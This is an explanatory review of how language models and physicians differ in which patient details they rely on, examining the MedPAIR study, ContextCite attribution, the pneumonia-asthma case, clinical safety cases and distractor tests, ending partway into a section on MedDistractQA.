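# Clinical risks when language models and physicians disagree about which patient information matters

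## How patient information reaches a model's answer and then the patient

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites estimates that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health. It also cites a survey of over 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool, for clinical queries. A patient's story nearly always contains more than the question requires, and a model and a physician given the same story do not always rely on the same parts of it. Sometimes the difference is harmless or the model relies on the better part, but sometimes the patient gets worse care.

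Clinical uses of these models fall roughly into prediction, advice and grading. In prediction, the model usually takes a health record (diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values, notes) and estimates the probability of an outcome, such as death or return to hospital within 30 days. In advice, it produces a diagnosis or a plan from a health record, a conversation with a patient or clinician, or a vignette (a short written patient case used in examinations and experiments). In grading, it marks clinical text written by a person or another model against a given criterion.

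The form of the input matters because somebody has often sorted the information before the model receives it, as when the writer of a vignette decides what belongs in the case. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized study with 1,298 members of the public and three models that are now several generations old. Given curated text, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios. When people described the problem in their own words, the relevant condition was identified in less than 34.5%. Health records have other gaps. For example, a patient may have stopped taking a medicine without anyone writing it down (Štajduhar, 2026, *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*).

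### Disagreement, wrong reliance, wrong answer

Relevance here means how much a piece of patient information should bear on the clinical question. Misalignment on relevance is a difference between the information a model relies on and the information physicians judge important. It is easily confused with the model relying on the wrong information or giving a wrong answer, but any one of the three can occur without the other two.

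A model can disagree with a physician about which patient information matters and still be right. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency physicians choose whom to test for a heart attack, and found signs that they neglect past laboratory results and vital signs. A model that made good use of these data would disagree with a physician who neglected them, but it would rely on the right information and give the right answer.

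Wrong reliance by itself is harder to notice. The same study suggests that physicians give chest pain more weight than it deserves, and a model trained on their notes could learn to do the same. The model and the physician would then agree, and when the patient did have a blocked artery, both would be right, so neither a comparison with physicians nor an accuracy score would expose the problem.

In a related case, Gu, Fu and colleagues (*The Illusion of Readiness*, 2025) collected 175 multiple-choice questions about medical images that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, and then removed the image. GPT-5 still chose correctly 37.71% of the time, compared with 66.28% with the image and 20% for random guessing. Some of those correct answers must have come from cues in the wording, familiar sets of options or memorized questions. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often declined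 to answer, which would be the better behaviour in a clinic. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, also score highly without images.

A model can also reach a wrong answer from the right information. Štajduhar mentions models that correctly read the values of a spirometry test, which measures breathing, but misjudged the pattern it showed. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* lists a similar failure in radiology, in which the model interprets each finding properly but does not combine the findings into a coherent diagnosis. A physician could agree with every detail the model used and still have to reject its conclusion.

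All of this depends on finding out what a model relied on, which is not simple. One way is to ask the model, but the reasons it states may differ from what determined its answer. How closely they match is called the model's faithfulness. The other way is context attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced the output, usually by removing parts and measuring the change. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to compare models with physician trainees.

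### From a misweighed detail to a harmed patient

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a hypothetical emergency in which a model's advice delays the diagnosis of a heart attack. A similar invented patient shows how many things have to go wrong in a row for such a delay to happen.

A 61-year-old woman with diabetes arrives with tightness across her chest and some nausea. She mentions moving a wardrobe two days ago. Her electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows a slight change. She is having a heart attack, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, would point to it.

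**The model misweighs a detail.** A junior doctor types the patient's story into a language model, and the output depends heavily on the wardrobe the patient lifted and hardly at all on her diabetes or ECG. The error is hard to spot because lifting does strain muscles, so the wardrobe has some relevance. A pure distractor, which is an added statement with no bearing on the correct answer, such as the wardrobe's colour, would be more obvious. The hospital could have caught the problem before it bought the system by running similar cases with and without a sentence like the one about the wardrobe and comparing the results.

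**The output changes.** The list now begins with muscle strain and anxiety, and the plan is painkillers and discharge. If heart attack still headed the list, the misweighing would have made no practical difference. The plan contains an error of commission, because it recommends inappropriate care, and an error of omission, because it leaves out the troponin test. A fixed rule outside the model could stop the error at this point by requiring a troponin test for chest pain with an ECG change, whatever the model's output. Such a rule would lead to many unnecessary blood tests for each heart attack it caught. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that safe triage requires this trade-off, because missing a catastrophe is worse than ordering a needless test, although the usual accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

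**The doctor acts on it.** The doctor sees "muscle strain" at the top of the screen and puts off the troponin test. This is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to early information or an earlier estimate when later evidence should change the judgment. If the doctor had typed "probably muscular" into the prompt, the model's answer might instead have reflected the doctor's view, an effect known as content steering. The hospital wants appropriate reliance, which means the doctor accepts the model's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

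*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong on purpose, so these percentages are not estimates of what would happen in a real clinic. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Our junior doctor might have done better by writing down a list of diagnoses before looking at the model's. That takes time, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes a dilemma in which clinicians either form their own opinion, in which case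 the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly.

**The patient is worse off.** Hours pass, and heart muscle dies that earlier treatment might have saved. A nurse may still catch the mistake by repeating the ECG when the pain returns, or a senior doctor may catch it by asking about troponin before signing the discharge. If the wardrobe really had caused the pain, the same badly reasoned advice would have done no harm.

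*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* provides data on part of this path, from a tool that ran inside the electronic record at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters; 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final documentation. In 118 encounters, the tool's advice led the clinician to fully remove a risk present in their first notes. Sivanathan and colleagues report that follow-up found no adverse patient outcomes from the harmful advice. This is only partly reassuring, because even if the follow-up reached all 67 patients, zero harms in 67 is compatible with a true rate of around 4%.

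### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known case of a model misjudging a patient detail predates language models by decades. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the story. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived.)

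Another team member's method produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld from asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

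The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but they dropped the neural networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change it.

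Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is death, g converts the predicted probability of death (the expected value of y) to log odds, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the contribution of one patient feature, and each fᵢⱼ is the contribution of a pair of features. Because the contributions are added together, a physician can inspect each one as a graph and delete it. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, perhaps because those patients also received care earlier. The original project had missed these last two patterns.

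No patient was harmed, because the project stopped at the first step. Asthma did predict survival in the model's data, which reflected the care patients had received, but the clinical question was what would happen to them without that care. A language model may learn the same sort of pattern from records, and developers could not remove it by deleting a single asthma term.

### Physician judgment as the standard

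The asthma rule fell because doctors found it odd, and this suggests a general policy of checking models against physicians. Laid out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Whether a detail matters depends on how a disease works and how hospitals respond to it, and physicians know about both.
2. Patient data contain associations that are real but do not answer the clinical question.
3. Accuracy on test patients will not expose these associations, because the test data contain them as well.
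4. Somebody therefore has to check the model's weighting against knowledge from outside the data, and physicians have that knowledge.

So where a model's weighting departs from that of physicians, one should treat the departure as an error until someone shows otherwise.

The pneumonia case seems to support premises 2 and 3 well. For premise 1, Habli and colleagues give a good example from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so a system may recommend more fluid for a patient who any clinician can see already has too much. It is less clear how much physicians know and whether they know the same things.

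HealthBench is a large collection of model answers to health questions, which physicians graded against written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 of its grading cases and found that physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of them. Differences in strictness explained little of the disagreement, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Agreement between a model grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same as between physicians. A model can hardly match a standard that physicians do not share, though this evidence is indirect because the physicians judged the quality of answers rather than the relevance of patient details.

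Physicians can also agree and be wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used data from 246,265 emergency visits to one hospital to train an algorithm (not a language model) to predict who would benefit from testing for a heart attack. They then used patients' later outcomes to judge whether the physicians or the algorithm had been right. By a common threshold, 62% of the tests were not cost-effective. Many high-risk patients also went untested and later had heart attacks or died. Testing rates happened to vary between shifts, so the researchers could compare similar patients who received different care. Among high-risk patients, more testing reduced deaths over the following year by 34.7%.

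Part of the explanation seems to be that physicians use too few signals. A statistical model with 49 variables best matched their testing decisions, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. The extra variables carried information that physicians were not using. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. Our invented patient, with her tightness and nausea, might have fared worse than a man with chest pain, whether or not a language model was involved.

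The algorithm's predictions can't be the standard either, because physicians had information it lacked. For some patients, the researchers also had the ECG tracing, which physicians see but the algorithm did not. Adding it lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of those patients, so the algorithm had been overestimating their risk without it. Recorded outcomes can't settle every dispute either, since they made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. The heart attack study is convincing because it could draw on variation in care, while the pneumonia data had no usable variation.

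The argument's conclusion therefore seems too strong. A departure from physician judgment is a good reason to investigate, and the investigation should examine outcomes under different care where such data exist. Where they do not, physician judgment is still the best check available, preferably from several physicians who have the full context.

### What a safety case must show

Engineers in other risky fields address such questions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument normally starts from the harm and works backwards. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) does this for a system that recommends sepsis treatment, starting from four defined clinical hazards.

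For chest pain, the hazard would be a missed heart attack. The safety case would have to show how often the model's advice leaves out a needed test, how often doctors at this hospital catch the omission, and what else catches it when they do not. A high score on vignettes does not establish any of these, and it may not even indicate which model is safer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) used 200 radiology questions and found that deployment conditions explained more of the variation in every safety measure than model family did. Because a doctor decides whether to follow the advice, the system under examination includes the doctor, as Habli and colleagues stress.

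England already requires something close to this. One national standard covers manufacturers of health software and another covers the organisations that use it. NHS guidance requires manufacturers to give those organisations their Clinical Safety Case Reports. Both standards are under review, partly because they do not adequately address the risks of artificial intelligence, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

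Many proposals rely on a clinician to review every output. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from the British medicines and devices regulator, warns against treating this review as a "fixed" safety control, because users may scrutinise a consistently accurate system less over time. A doctor who has seen the model handle two hundred chest pain cases correctly may read its next list less closely than the first. The hospital therefore has to measure how often its doctors catch the model's errors for as long as the system is in use.

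## The MedPAIR study of which sentences physicians and models find relevant

If a hospital could tell which parts of a case a model relied on, it could catch a misweighed detail before any doctor saw the model's advice. In May 2025 Hao and colleagues released MedPAIR, a dataset for comparing which sentences of a case matter to models and to physician trainees. It contains 1,300 examination questions about patients, relevance judgments from 36 trainees, and corresponding estimates for four language models. They presented the work that November at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The study involved no patients or clinical decisions, so it bears only on the first two steps of the chest pain example, where the model misweighs a detail and its output changes.

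### How the trainees labelled the cases

The researchers drew the questions from four existing sets. They used the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models. Medbullets imitates the later stages of the US medical licensing examination. The JAMA Clinical Challenge questions describe difficult real cases from a medical journal, and MedXpertQA is a deliberately hard collection with ten answer options per question. MMLU and Medbullets supplied 250 questions each, and JAMA Clinical Challenge and MedXpertQA supplied 750 each.

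Most of the trainees were medical students in the later years of their studies. For each question, a trainee chose an answer and then gave every sentence of the case one of three labels. "High relevance" meant information needed to answer correctly. "Low relevance" meant context or minor clues, including details that might help rule out alternatives. "Irrelevant" meant information with no bearing on the answer. At least three trainees worked on each question and spent a little over three minutes on it.

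The researchers then kept only the sets of labels from trainees who had answered the question correctly, which were 2,918 of 6,224. These covered 1,404 questions. The researchers excluded 104 of those because every sentence was highly relevant and there was nothing to remove, which left 1,300 questions.

The researchers combined the labels by averaging them, counting "high" as 1, "low" as 0.5 and "irrelevant" as 0. They classed a sentence as highly relevant if it averaged above 0.66 and irrelevant if it averaged below 0.33. The result can differ from the majority's view, although they call the method a majority vote. For example, one "high" and two "lows" average 0.67, so the sentence counts as highly relevant even though two of the three trainees rated it "low". On average, only about two trainees' labels remained per question, and for some questions the standard is based on a single trainee's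 labels.

### How ContextCite scores a sentence

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of context attribution that deletes sentences at random and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. Suppose a case has d sentences and the model has already given an answer R. The method works as follows.

1. Decide at random which sentences to keep, each with probability ½. Write the result as a list v, with vᵢ = 1 if sentence i stays and vᵢ = 0 if it goes.
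2. Give the model the shortened case and calculate f(v), the probability that it would still produce R.
3. Convert this probability to log odds, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. Probabilities cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, and log odds have no such limits.
4. Repeat this with new random deletions, 32 times or more, and fit the equation g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d.

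The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i and estimates how much including that sentence raises the log odds of the answer.

To use invented numbers for the chest pain patient, suppose the model answers "muscle strain" with a probability of 0.88, a log odds of 2. Deleting the sentence about the wardrobe lowers the probability to 0.27, a log odds of −1, so that sentence scores about 3. Deleting the mention of her diabetes changes nothing, so it scores 0. Deleting the ECG raises the probability to 0.95, a log odds of about 3, so the ECG scores −1. The model treated the ECG as evidence against muscle strain but gave it too little weight.

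Thirty-two deletions are often enough for a long text because the fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. They tested the method on encyclopedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. It predicted the effect of deletions better than the alternatives they tried. When they hid a malicious instruction in the text, the method ranked it as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

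The method may work less well on medical vignettes. The equation assumes that the effects of sentences add up, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail when several sentences carry the same information. If one sentence mentions diabetes and another mentions insulin, deleting either may change little, and both could get low scores even though the model's answer depends on the diabetes. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain, for example by removing the noun that a later "it" refers to.

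A low score can also mean that the model had already learned the information in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared a model's scores before and after further training that taught it some of the relevant facts. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the agreement between ContextCite's rankings before and after was only 0.42, where 1 means full agreement. A patient's details are not normally in a model's training data, but the JAMA cases were public, and a model may have learned some of them together with their answers. It could then answer correctly while relying on hardly any of the sentences it was given.

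The rankings may not be very stable either. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports running ContextCite on six-page documents with a small Qwen model, first with 64 deletions and then with 128. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.46, and their top three passages typically had only one or two in common. Computation is one reason to keep the number of deletions low, because ContextCite has to fit a new equation for every example. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes a successor method that avoids this.

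### Turning scores into labels

Hao and colleagues applied ContextCite to three downloadable models, Llama-70B, Qwen-72B and Qwen-14B. The models had to reply with a single option letter, so the scores describe how each sentence affected the probability of that letter.

To compare the trainees' labels with ContextCite's numerical scores, the researchers counted the sentences that the trainees had marked relevant for each question and called this number k. They labeled the k sentences with the highest ContextCite scores "high relevance" for the model, and the others "low relevance" or "irrelevant" in order of score.

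This procedure labels as many sentences relevant for the model as the trainees chose, whatever the model relied on. If the model based its answer on a single sentence, the procedure would still label k sentences relevant, and if LASSO had set the other weights to zero, the choice of the rest would be arbitrary. The procedure also ranks sentences by raw score, so a sentence that counted strongly against the answer goes to the bottom. In the chest pain example, the ECG would come last and might be labelled irrelevant, although it influenced the model more than the diabetes did.

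The researchers handled GPT-4o differently. They gave it the trainees' instructions three times, asked it to label each sentence itself, and took the majority label. They do not explain why, but it is probably because ContextCite requires the probability of one particular answer after every deletion, which is easy to compute for a downloaded model and harder for one that OpenAI offers only as a service.

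The reasons a model states do not always reflect what influenced its answer, so asking it which sentences matter and measuring each sentence's influence can give different results. The trainees' labels are also self-reports. GPT-4o's agreement with the trainees therefore compares two sets of self-reports, whereas the figures for the other three models compare measured influence with self-reports. Ranking all four models on one scale makes little sense until someone applies both methods to the same model and compares the results.

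### How far the models agreed with the trainees

Hao and colleagues use "concordance" to mean the overlap between the two sets of highly relevant sentences. Concordance ranged from 44.9% for Qwen-72B to 65.9% for Llama-70B. The table also gives accuracy before and after the less relevant sentences were removed. Its "reweighted" column is a recalculation, explained in the discussion of removal.

| Model | Instrument | Concordance with trainees | Accuracy, full cases (reported) | Accuracy, full cases (reweighted) | Accuracy after removal |
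|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | ContextCite | 65.9% | 30.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen-14B | ContextCite | 56.2% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | Self-report | 47.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-72B | ContextCite | 44.9% | 35.1% | 53.1% | 61.5% |

The study gives no chance level, so it is hard to tell whether these concordance figures are low. If a case has n sentences and both sides choose k of them at random, an average of k/n of their choices will overlap. The cases average about 21 sentences, so random selection would reach 48% if the trainees typically chose ten, slightly above Qwen-72B's result, but only 24% if they typically chose five, well below every model's result.

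The study's sample case raises a further doubt. A 29-year-old woman has had low back pain for five days. Her new job involves walking several miles a day, the pain does not spread and followed no injury, and she takes only oral contraceptives. The trainees marked the first of the case's four sentences as highly relevant, two as low relevance and one as irrelevant, yet Llama-70B has three highly relevant sentences. This would make sense if k also counted the trainees' low-relevance sentences, but then a random choice of three of the four sentences would include the one the trainees marked highly relevant 75% of the time.

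Hao and colleagues suggest that Llama-70B overestimated the importance of the walking. It may have, but unless the printed case is abridged, nobody could answer it reliably from any choice of sentences. The correct answer is "right-on-right sacral torsion", one of ten disorders of the base of the spine on the list. The printed case contains no examination findings and nothing to distinguish this disorder from its mirror image, "left-on-left sacral torsion".

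MedPAIR also lacks an upper reference point, since it does not report how often trainees agreed with one another about relevance. In a survey afterwards, 58.6% of respondents called the task moderately ambiguous, so the trainees probably disagreed about some sentences, as the HealthBench physicians did about grades.

On three of the four question sets, the two most accurate models, GPT-4o and Qwen-72B, agreed least with the trainees. On the MMLU questions, Qwen-72B had a concordance of 26.9% with the trainees and answered 89.3% correctly, while Llama-70B had a concordance of 70.7% and answered 77.9% correctly. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital that chose between them by concordance would have picked a less accurate one.

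The description of the disagreements raises more concern about patient safety than the percentages do. Hao and colleagues report that models often gave weight to an extreme laboratory value that was irrelevant to the question, and sometimes missed a subtle finding that the trainees considered crucial. Either error could plausibly delay a diagnosis. The researchers do not count how often each error occurred or how often it led to a wrong answer.

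### What happened when the less relevant sentences were removed

The researchers next deleted every sentence that the trainees had not marked highly relevant and tested the models on the questions again. GPT-4o's reported overall score rose from 39.3% to 73.0%, and Llama-70B's rose from 30.0% to 62.2%.

Most of that improvement seems to come from a change in the questions. MedXpertQA, a hard set on which GPT-4o scored 16.4%, makes up about 60% of the four original sets but only 24% of the final 1,300 questions. For GPT-4o, Qwen-72B and Llama-70B, the "before" totals match an average over the original sets, while the "after" totals follow the mix of the 1,300, closely for the first two and roughly for Llama-70B. The reweighted column in the table applies the mix of the 1,300 to the "before" scores too, which shrinks GPT-4o's gain from 34 percentage points to about 12 and Qwen-72B's from 26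 to about 8. Qwen-14B is the only model whose reported totals both fit the 1,300 questions, and it gained 0.7 points.

Even the reweighted gains are probably overestimates. The study kept a question only if at least one trainee had answered it correctly, so the retained questions are likely easier than the rest of their sets. The trainees' improvement from 48.3% to 67.2% has the same weakness, because in the second round they answered only 248 of the retained questions.

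Hao and colleagues have since put a revised analysis on the study's project page. It pools 933 questions and fixes the problem of mismatched questions by using the same ones in every condition and counting a missing answer as wrong. It also uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. However, the charts highlight the best result among several ways of choosing sentences, which favours finding an improvement, and they mark statistical significance only for gains.

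The researchers also tested whose choice of sentences helped GPT-4o most. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy changed when it received only the sentences each source had marked highly relevant.

| Source of the selection | MMLU | JAMA | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +24.8 |
| GPT-4o (self-report) | +1.8 | +10.4 | +8.6 | +8.8 |
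| Qwen-72B (ContextCite) | −1.8 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +24.6 |
| Llama-70B (ContextCite) | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +22.4 |

GPT-4o's own labels never reduced its accuracy, and on three of the four sets they worked about as well as the trainees' labels. They were the weakest only on MedXpertQA. The selections that reduced accuracy came from ContextCite. Hao and colleagues write that GPT-4o's labels were the least reliable and sometimes reduced its performance, but the figures do not support this.

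GPT-4o's labels matched the trainees' on fewer than half of the highly relevant sentences, yet its labels were about as useful as theirs on those three sets. Perhaps a case often contains several groups of sentences that would each be enough for a correct answer, and two physicians who reach the same diagnosis may also cite different findings as their reasons. If so, much of the disagreement on relevance in MedPAIR would not affect patients.

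The MedXpertQA column is odd because Qwen-72B answered only 16.2% of these questions correctly, yet the sentences that supported its mostly wrong answers apparently helped GPT-4o as much as the trainees' selection did. This could happen if the "after" questions were easier than the "before" questions, but that would not explain why GPT-4o's own selection helped so much less.

### The spurious rate

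Average accuracy can hide changes in both directions, so Hao and colleagues define a separate measure for answers that seem to depend on the deleted text. Let S be all the sentences in a case, S⁺ the ones that remain after removal, f the model and Y the correct answer. The spurious rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong after removal:

SR(f) = (number of questions with f(S) = Y and f(S⁺) ≠ Y) / (number of questions with f(S) = Y).

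Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with the full text. After removal, 54 of those 60 are still right and 6 are wrong, so the spurious rate is 6/60, or 10%. Total accuracy still rises from 60% to 66% if 12 of the other 40 questions go from wrong to right.

The reported rates range from 1.6% for Llama-70B on MMLU to 18.5% for Qwen-14B on Medbullets. GPT-4o's rates stay between 2.1% and 6.5%. However, these figures do not seem to follow the formula. The caption describes them as a proportion of questions, and 15 of the 16 equal a whole number divided by the total number of questions in the set. In the example above, that calculation would give 6% instead of 10%.

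The difference is large for a model that gets many questions wrong. Qwen-14B answered 40.9% of the Medbullets questions correctly with the full text. If it lost correct answers on 18.5% of all the questions, it lost about 45% of its correct answers.

Qwen-14B's accuracy on Medbullets nevertheless rose slightly, to 44.2%. Since 18.5% of its answers went from right to wrong, about 22% must have gone from wrong to right, so its result changed on roughly two questions in five. A model that changes its answers this much may simply be unstable. Hao and colleagues cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 10% when the same prompt was repeated. Interpreting the spurious rate would require knowing how many answers change when the model sees the full text twice, and how many change when the same number of sentences are deleted at random.

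### What the four possible outcomes prove

Each question can end in one of four ways, depending on whether the model is right before and after removal.

When the model answers correctly both with and without the deleted sentences, those sentences were not necessary for the correct answer. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the same information as a human, but it may still have used the sentences when they were present and relied on something else when they were removed. It may also have recognized a published case or picked up a cue in the answer options, as GPT-5 did with some of the missing images.

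When the model is wrong both before and after sentences are removed, MedPAIR concludes that the question is hard or the model is weak. But the model might also have misjudged the relevance of the remaining sentences, for example by giving a fever too much weight and a heart murmur too little. Because the scoring records only right and wrong, it also misses a change from one wrong answer to another. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, a wrong answer of "pneumonia" leads to treatment in hospital, whereas "anxiety" may lead to discharge.

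The researchers find it most revealing when a model's answer changes from right to wrong, because the model may have relied on text that a human would consider irrelevant. However, they removed the low-relevance sentences along with the irrelevant ones, and their instructions classed details that rule out other conditions as low relevance. A model that uses "no recent travel" to rule out malaria is reasoning well, but it could lose a correct answer when that sentence is removed. The inference also assumes that a human could answer correctly from the remaining sentences, but trainees who saw only those sentences got about a third of their answers wrong.

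The last outcome, from wrong to right, suggests that the extra text had distracted the model. This is plausible given another result, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues cut texts down to the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest for a model's original answer. The model's accuracy rose on two sets of general questions, without any use of human labels. In MedPAIR, accuracy may also have improved because the choice of sentences gave the answer away. Distractor experiments avoid that problem because nobody has to know the answer to decide which sentence to remove.

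### Whether the remaining text hints at the answer

Only trainees who had answered correctly contributed labels, and they labelled the sentences after choosing their answer. Their instructions were to keep sentences that "directly answer the medical question". For a question about diagnosis, this meant sentences with diagnostic criteria for the condition. A negative history that contradicted the diagnosis belonged in the low-relevance group, so removing that group tended to remove evidence against the correct answer along with the irrelevant details.

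A trainee who had chosen "heart attack" for the woman with chest pain would keep the tightness, the diabetes and the ECG, and delete the detail about the wardrobe. Almost any reader would do better with that shortened version. But the doctor who first sees her cannot produce it, because deciding whether the wardrobe matters is a large part of the diagnosis.

The size of this effect is unknown. GPT-4o's labels provide a partial check if the researchers did not filter them by whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. On JAMA and Medbullets, its labels were about as helpful as the trainees', so perhaps labelers did not need to know the correct answer there. A better test would have one group of trainees label the sentences before seeing the answer options and another group label them after choosing a wrong answer. If the second group's sentences led models towards the wrong answers those trainees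 had chosen, that would confirm that the labels give models a hint about the answer.

MedPAIR used only the labels from trainees who answered correctly, because the full set would have included the opinions of many people who had misunderstood the case. Even the correct group contains some who guessed, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. GPT-4o was more accurate than the trainees on every set except MedXpertQA, so for many of these questions, less accurate test-takers were judging which information the model should have used.

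Practising physicians might judge relevance differently. A board-certified physician who reviewed the labels found that the sentences labelled less relevant contained more about medication, allergies, travel and smoking. These details seldom decide the answer to an examination question, but a doctor needs to know about a penicillin allergy before prescribing an antibiotic. A hospital that shortened its records using the method that raised accuracy in MedPAIR could cause the omissions it wanted to prevent.

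All four models are now several generations old, and the project page lists no newer ones. Newer models would probably score higher on the full cases, so removing sentences would have less room to improve their scores. It is unclear whether they would also agree more with physicians about relevance, since the more accurate models in MedPAIR did not.

### A later audit that asked clinicians about surprising influences

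MedPAIR gives each sentence one label for the whole question. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, argue that relevance depends on the diagnosis being considered, because the same finding can support one disease and count against another. They tested five small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 900 cases from three datasets. In the main dataset, each case had eight pieces of evidence, and they tested every combination of shown and hidden evidence.

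For each combination T they calculated a margin, v(T), which is the model's log probability for a diagnosis minus that of its closest rival. They then looked for groups of findings with an effect beyond that of their parts. For two findings a and b, the interaction is

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither).

If the margin is 0 with neither finding, 1 with either one alone and 4 with both, the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Chest tightness and a changed ECG might reasonably combine this way, since each makes the other stronger evidence.

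Five medically trained reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions without knowing which model produced them. They found 111 clinically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. The sample deliberately covered several types of interaction, so these numbers are not error rates for ordinary use. But they suggest that an unexpected influence on a diagnosis is often defensible, and that someone should examine it before calling it an error.

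All 11 invalid cases involved findings that were absent or belonged to another part of the body. For example, "no recent travel" raised a model's support for asthma, and skin findings raised support for a hernia in the groin. The audit's automatic rules had flagged these 11 cases and 9 others as misuse of absent findings, but the reviewers accepted the other 9, so by their standard the flags were wrong nearly half the time.

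Deleting one finding at a time, the simplest form of context attribution, would have found none of the 11. Deleting findings in pairs would have found four. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Liao and colleagues selected the 11 from an analysis that included groups of three. ContextCite deletes many sentences at once, but its equation has no terms for combinations of sentences, so it could also miss such effects.

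Liao and colleagues also checked whether the suspicious findings changed the diagnosis. Removing the skin findings from the hernia case did not change the final prediction, so a doctor would have seen the same diagnosis despite the faulty influence. A family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, had more effect. Without it, one model became much less confident in that diagnosis but still ranked it first, while another ranked a different disease first.

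## Irrelevant remarks and writing style that change a model's answer

The MedPAIR researchers removed sentences from cases, and their choice of sentences may have hinted at the answer. Other researchers insert a sentence that has nothing to do with the patient's illness and see whether the model's answer changes. Some experiments add no information and only rewrite the patient's message in another tone, with another gender or with typing errors.

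### Remarks about aunts, fish and star signs

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built the MedDistractQA test from MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. For each question, they took a medical term from a wrong answer option and had GPT-4o write a short, clinically irrelevant sentence containing the term. In the "bystander" version, the condition belongs to someone else, such as an aunt's fish that has a heart attack. In the "nonliteral" version, the word has another meaning, such as Cancer as the patient's zodiac sign.

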